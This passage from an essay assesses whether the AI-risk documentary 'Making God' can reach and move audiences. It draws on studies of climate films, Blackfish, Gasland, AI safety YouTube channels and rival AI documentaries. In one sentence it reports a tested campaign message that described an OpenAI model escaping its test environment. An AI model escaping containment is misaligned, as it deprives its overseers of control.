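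*Making God* should do better than that. The rates cover all submissions, including films made with very little money or experience, while this one has about $1.6 million in funding, experienced co-producers, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stephen Fry on screen. However, the festivals' decisions aren't really independent, because a weakness that leads one to reject the film will probably count against it at the others.

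A streaming service can also buy a film that no festival has shown. Insight Film's two Netflix documentaries are an encouraging precedent. But two films are a small sample, and their subjects (the Apollo 13 accident and abuse in the Boy Scouts of America) were already well known to American audiences.

In November 2026 a Manifund user asked him how likely a major streaming sale was. He replied, "I can't give you an honest number right now," because so much depended on the finished film and on festival selection. He was growing more confident as the film took shape, but he had listed failure to sell it as a risk in his latest appeal. He also hopes to earn some revenue from cinema screenings.

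Even a sale would not guarantee the audience Axiotes described in his pitch. He wrote that hundreds of millions of subscribers would be better informed, but most subscribers never watch any given documentary. *Blackfish* had nearly 21 million viewers in a single month, according to *Nature documentaries as catalysts for change* (Boissat, Thomas-Walters and Veríssimo, 2021). That was an exceptional result, but only about a tenth of the 200 million subscribers he was counting on.

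### What earlier films did to their audiences

*An Inconvenient Truth* briefly changed what some people did. In *The Al Gore Effect*, Jacobsen (2011) used one American retailer's records of 12,902 purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments towards projects that cut emissions, and a list of every zip code where a cinema showed the film. In the two months after the film's release, purchases within ten miles of those zip codes rose by about 50 per cent relative to purchases further away. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release and did so again later, so the film is the most likely cause.

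By the fifth month the effect was close to zero. Most of the offsets lasted a year, and Jacobsen found no second rise in purchases when they ran out, though the retailer hadn't sent reminders. The 50 per cent increase amounted to only 182 extra purchases, worth $16,150. In a poll that summer, the share of Americans who blamed global warming on human activity rose from 41 to 50 per cent. Jacobsen thought the film might explain part of that rise, but he couldn't test it.

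The psychologist Jessica Nolan (2010) surveyed people who saw the same film and asked them a month later what they had done. The film made them better informed and more willing to cut their emissions, but The Conversation's *Ten years on* reports that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action.

In *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications* (2014), Howell followed viewers of *The Age of Stupid* for much longer. The makers of this 2009 British film wanted "to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists", an ambition very like Axiotes's. Howell surveyed 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema before and after the film, and 104 of them answered a follow-up survey 15 months later. The share who thought they could do something about climate change rose from 89 to 94 per cent during the screening, then fell below 87 per cent. Twenty of them had said the film persuaded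 them to holiday without flying that year, but nine of those twenty flew.

The result that should worry Axiotes most is the drop in support for lobbying. Before the film, 89 per cent of the group thought it was worth lobbying politicians about climate change, and 15 months later only 80 per cent did. The film may not have caused the drop, because Howell had no comparison group and the Copenhagen climate summit had ended without a binding treaty in the meantime. But the film clearly hadn't produced a lasting increase in support for lobbying.

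Nearly 87 per cent of Howell's viewers were "very concerned" about climate change before watching. She thought a less committed audience might show a clearer long-term effect. This is a good argument for Axiotes's plan to use streaming, since people may watch a film at home that they would not buy a ticket to see.

### From watching to protesting

Most of these results concern people's private choices, whereas Axiotes wants to change what companies and governments do. *Blackfish* is a closer comparison. SeaWorld stopped breeding killer whales in March 2016, three years after *Blackfish* premiered.

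Boissat and colleagues interviewed 26 people from marine parks, zoos, animal welfare groups, universities and *Blackfish* itself, and asked each to rank possible causes of the fall in SeaWorld's share price. Fifteen put the film first. The researchers also checked other explanations. The economy seems an unlikely one, because in 2013 attendance fell by 5 per cent at SeaWorld's Orlando park and 3 per cent at its Californian one, while attendance at Universal's parks in the same two states rose by 14 and 4 per cent.

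Six of the 26 had worked on *Blackfish* or appeared in it, although the film had support in every group. Some of the decline in attendance in 2013 probably had other causes. National Geographic (2014) reported that attendance across the company's parks had already dropped by 4.7 per cent in the first nine months of that year, before CNN showed the film to a mass audience in October. Revenue rose by 2 per cent in the same months.

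*Blackfish* also had advantages that *Making God* may lack. CNN broadcast it 40 or 50 times, and campaigners had opposed captivity for decades. Viewers angry with SeaWorld could visit another theme park. The race to AGI involves several companies, their investors and more than one government, and no ordinary purchase gives a viewer that much influence over it.

The pace of change is also a problem. If *Making God* opened at Sundance in January 2027 and took as long as *Blackfish* to get a result, the result would come in March 2030, at the end of the period Axiotes thought would be decisive.

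The best evidence that a film can lead to protest, and protest to new rules, comes from *Gasland*, a 2010 documentary about fracking for natural gas. *No Fracking Way!* (Vasi, Walker and colleagues, 2015) found that local screenings contributed to campaigns against fracking in Pennsylvania, Ohio, New York and neighbouring areas. Those campaigns made local policymakers "significantly more likely" to try to ban fracking, according to the University of Iowa, where Vasi worked. Activists may have chosen to show the film where opposition was already growing, which makes the film's effect harder to isolate.

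Unlike watching Netflix at home, a local screening brings neighbours together, often with someone who can tell them about the next council meeting. Axiotes's published plans cover festivals, cinemas and streaming, so adding community screenings would be sensible. National governments will make most of the rules he wants, but local authorities can often refuse permission for a data centre, and residents can influence that decision.

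Data centres also came up in the message that worked best in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The American research firm ran the tests in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about what they were hearing. All four groups responded well to this message, a case for safety rules that began with present problems such as data centres, jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model escaping its test environment, and ended with future catastrophes.

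Axiotes already planned to cover both job losses and AI-assisted bioweapons, so the findings support his approach. But they only measure immediate reactions, and that was also when the climate films looked most successful.

### Would YouTube videos be better value?

Donors who want the public to hear about AI risk can also pay for online videos. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) compared channels by "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar. They multiplied total viewing time by scores for the audience's influence, how well the videos get their message across, and how closely that message matches what the donor wants to say. Good channels achieved about 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar.

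To match that, a $1.6 million film would need 240 to 480 million adjusted minutes. If *Making God* lasts 90 minutes and gets a score of 1 on all three measures, between 2.7 and 5.3 million people would have to watch it to the end. An audience as large as *Blackfish*'s would easily be enough. Without a buyer, the film would almost certainly fall short. Abramovitch and Chen subtract earnings from costs, so a good sale price would lower the target.

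The ranking's numbers are rough. Michaël Trazzi, whose channels were in it, said it contained serious errors about his short videos, which he thought should score 389 instead of 18. Abramovitch rejected part of the correction because it left out Trazzi's unpaid work.

*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* (2025) argues that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to make people act. This applies especially to *Making God*. Letters to MPs, like those that followed Narouei's campaign at ControlAI, would be a better measure of its success than any viewing figure.

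### Can the film be objective?

The pitch's promise of objectivity is hard to reconcile with its aim of getting viewers to take political action. Axiotes and Narouei may well have decided before they started filming that people should be worried. In March 2026 Axiotes wrote that they were asking "whether anyone is going to stop it", which assumes that someone should. Several of the interviewees he has named, including Hinton, Roman Yampolskiy and Holly Elmore, are known for their warnings about AI.

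In his defence, an investigative journalist can reach a firm conclusion and still report honestly. The film's honesty depends on whether it presents the strongest evidence against its own view and makes clear which claims are speculative. Giving equal time to both sides would not be enough. *The AI Doc*, a rival documentary, features both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to wipe out humanity, and the technology enthusiast Peter Diamandis, but Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* still accused it of making the most extreme pessimists look reasonable.

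Axiotes has a practical reason to be careful as well. Some of the people Boissat and colleagues interviewed thought CNN's reputation had led viewers to treat *Blackfish* as news rather than propaganda. A campaigning film loses that advantage if critics can show that it misled people.

### Is anyone else making this film?

Axiotes called his project neglected because most AI documentaries assumed that viewers already knew a lot. That was a fair argument in April 2025, but at least three feature documentaries for general audiences appeared in 2026.

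Michael Liedtke's *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk* (2026), an Associated Press report, covers two other AI documentaries. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* follows its co-director Daniel Roher as he looks for reasons to be hopeful before the birth of his son. Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, interviewed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, Adam Bhala Lough spent months asking Altman, the head of OpenAI, for an interview, then commissioned a chatbot that imitates Altman and made it the main character.

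Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* premiered at the Tribeca Festival in June. It features Hinton at length, along with engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Variety's *Nick Holt on Tribeca Doc 'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About'* (2026), Holt began work in September 2024, so he was already making the film when Axiotes wrote his pitch.

*Machine God*, a separate documentary with a similar name, is by John Greer, Lei Huang and the physicist Steve Hsu. They say on Manifund that they particularly want "elites and people in power" to understand existential risk. They had submitted a rough cut to Sundance and SXSW by August 2026, so the two films may be competing for the same places. Elmore and Yampolskiy gave interviews for both films.

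Axiotes says *Making God* is different because it is accessible, darkly comic and about the public's right to know what companies are building in its name. The focus on the right to know is the most distinctive of these. Many films aim to be accessible, and Roher and Holt both had better access to the AI companies than Axiotes has announced.

He now describes the film as a "worthwhile accompaniment" to other work on AI, which is a more modest claim than neglect and easier to defend. Howell cites marketing research in which people remembered a message better after seeing several linked advertisements over time. *Blackfish* followed *The Cove*, a documentary about the capture of dolphins. Chen worried that *Machine God* would have limited appeal as a film of talking heads and that *The AI Doc* might have covered the same ground, but he still thought it was worth having "many shots on goal".

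That reasoning makes sense for a donor who wants the public to hear about AI risk from as many sources as possible. But a streaming service that already has one AI documentary may see less need for another, and Axiotes needs a streaming service to reach the audience he promised.
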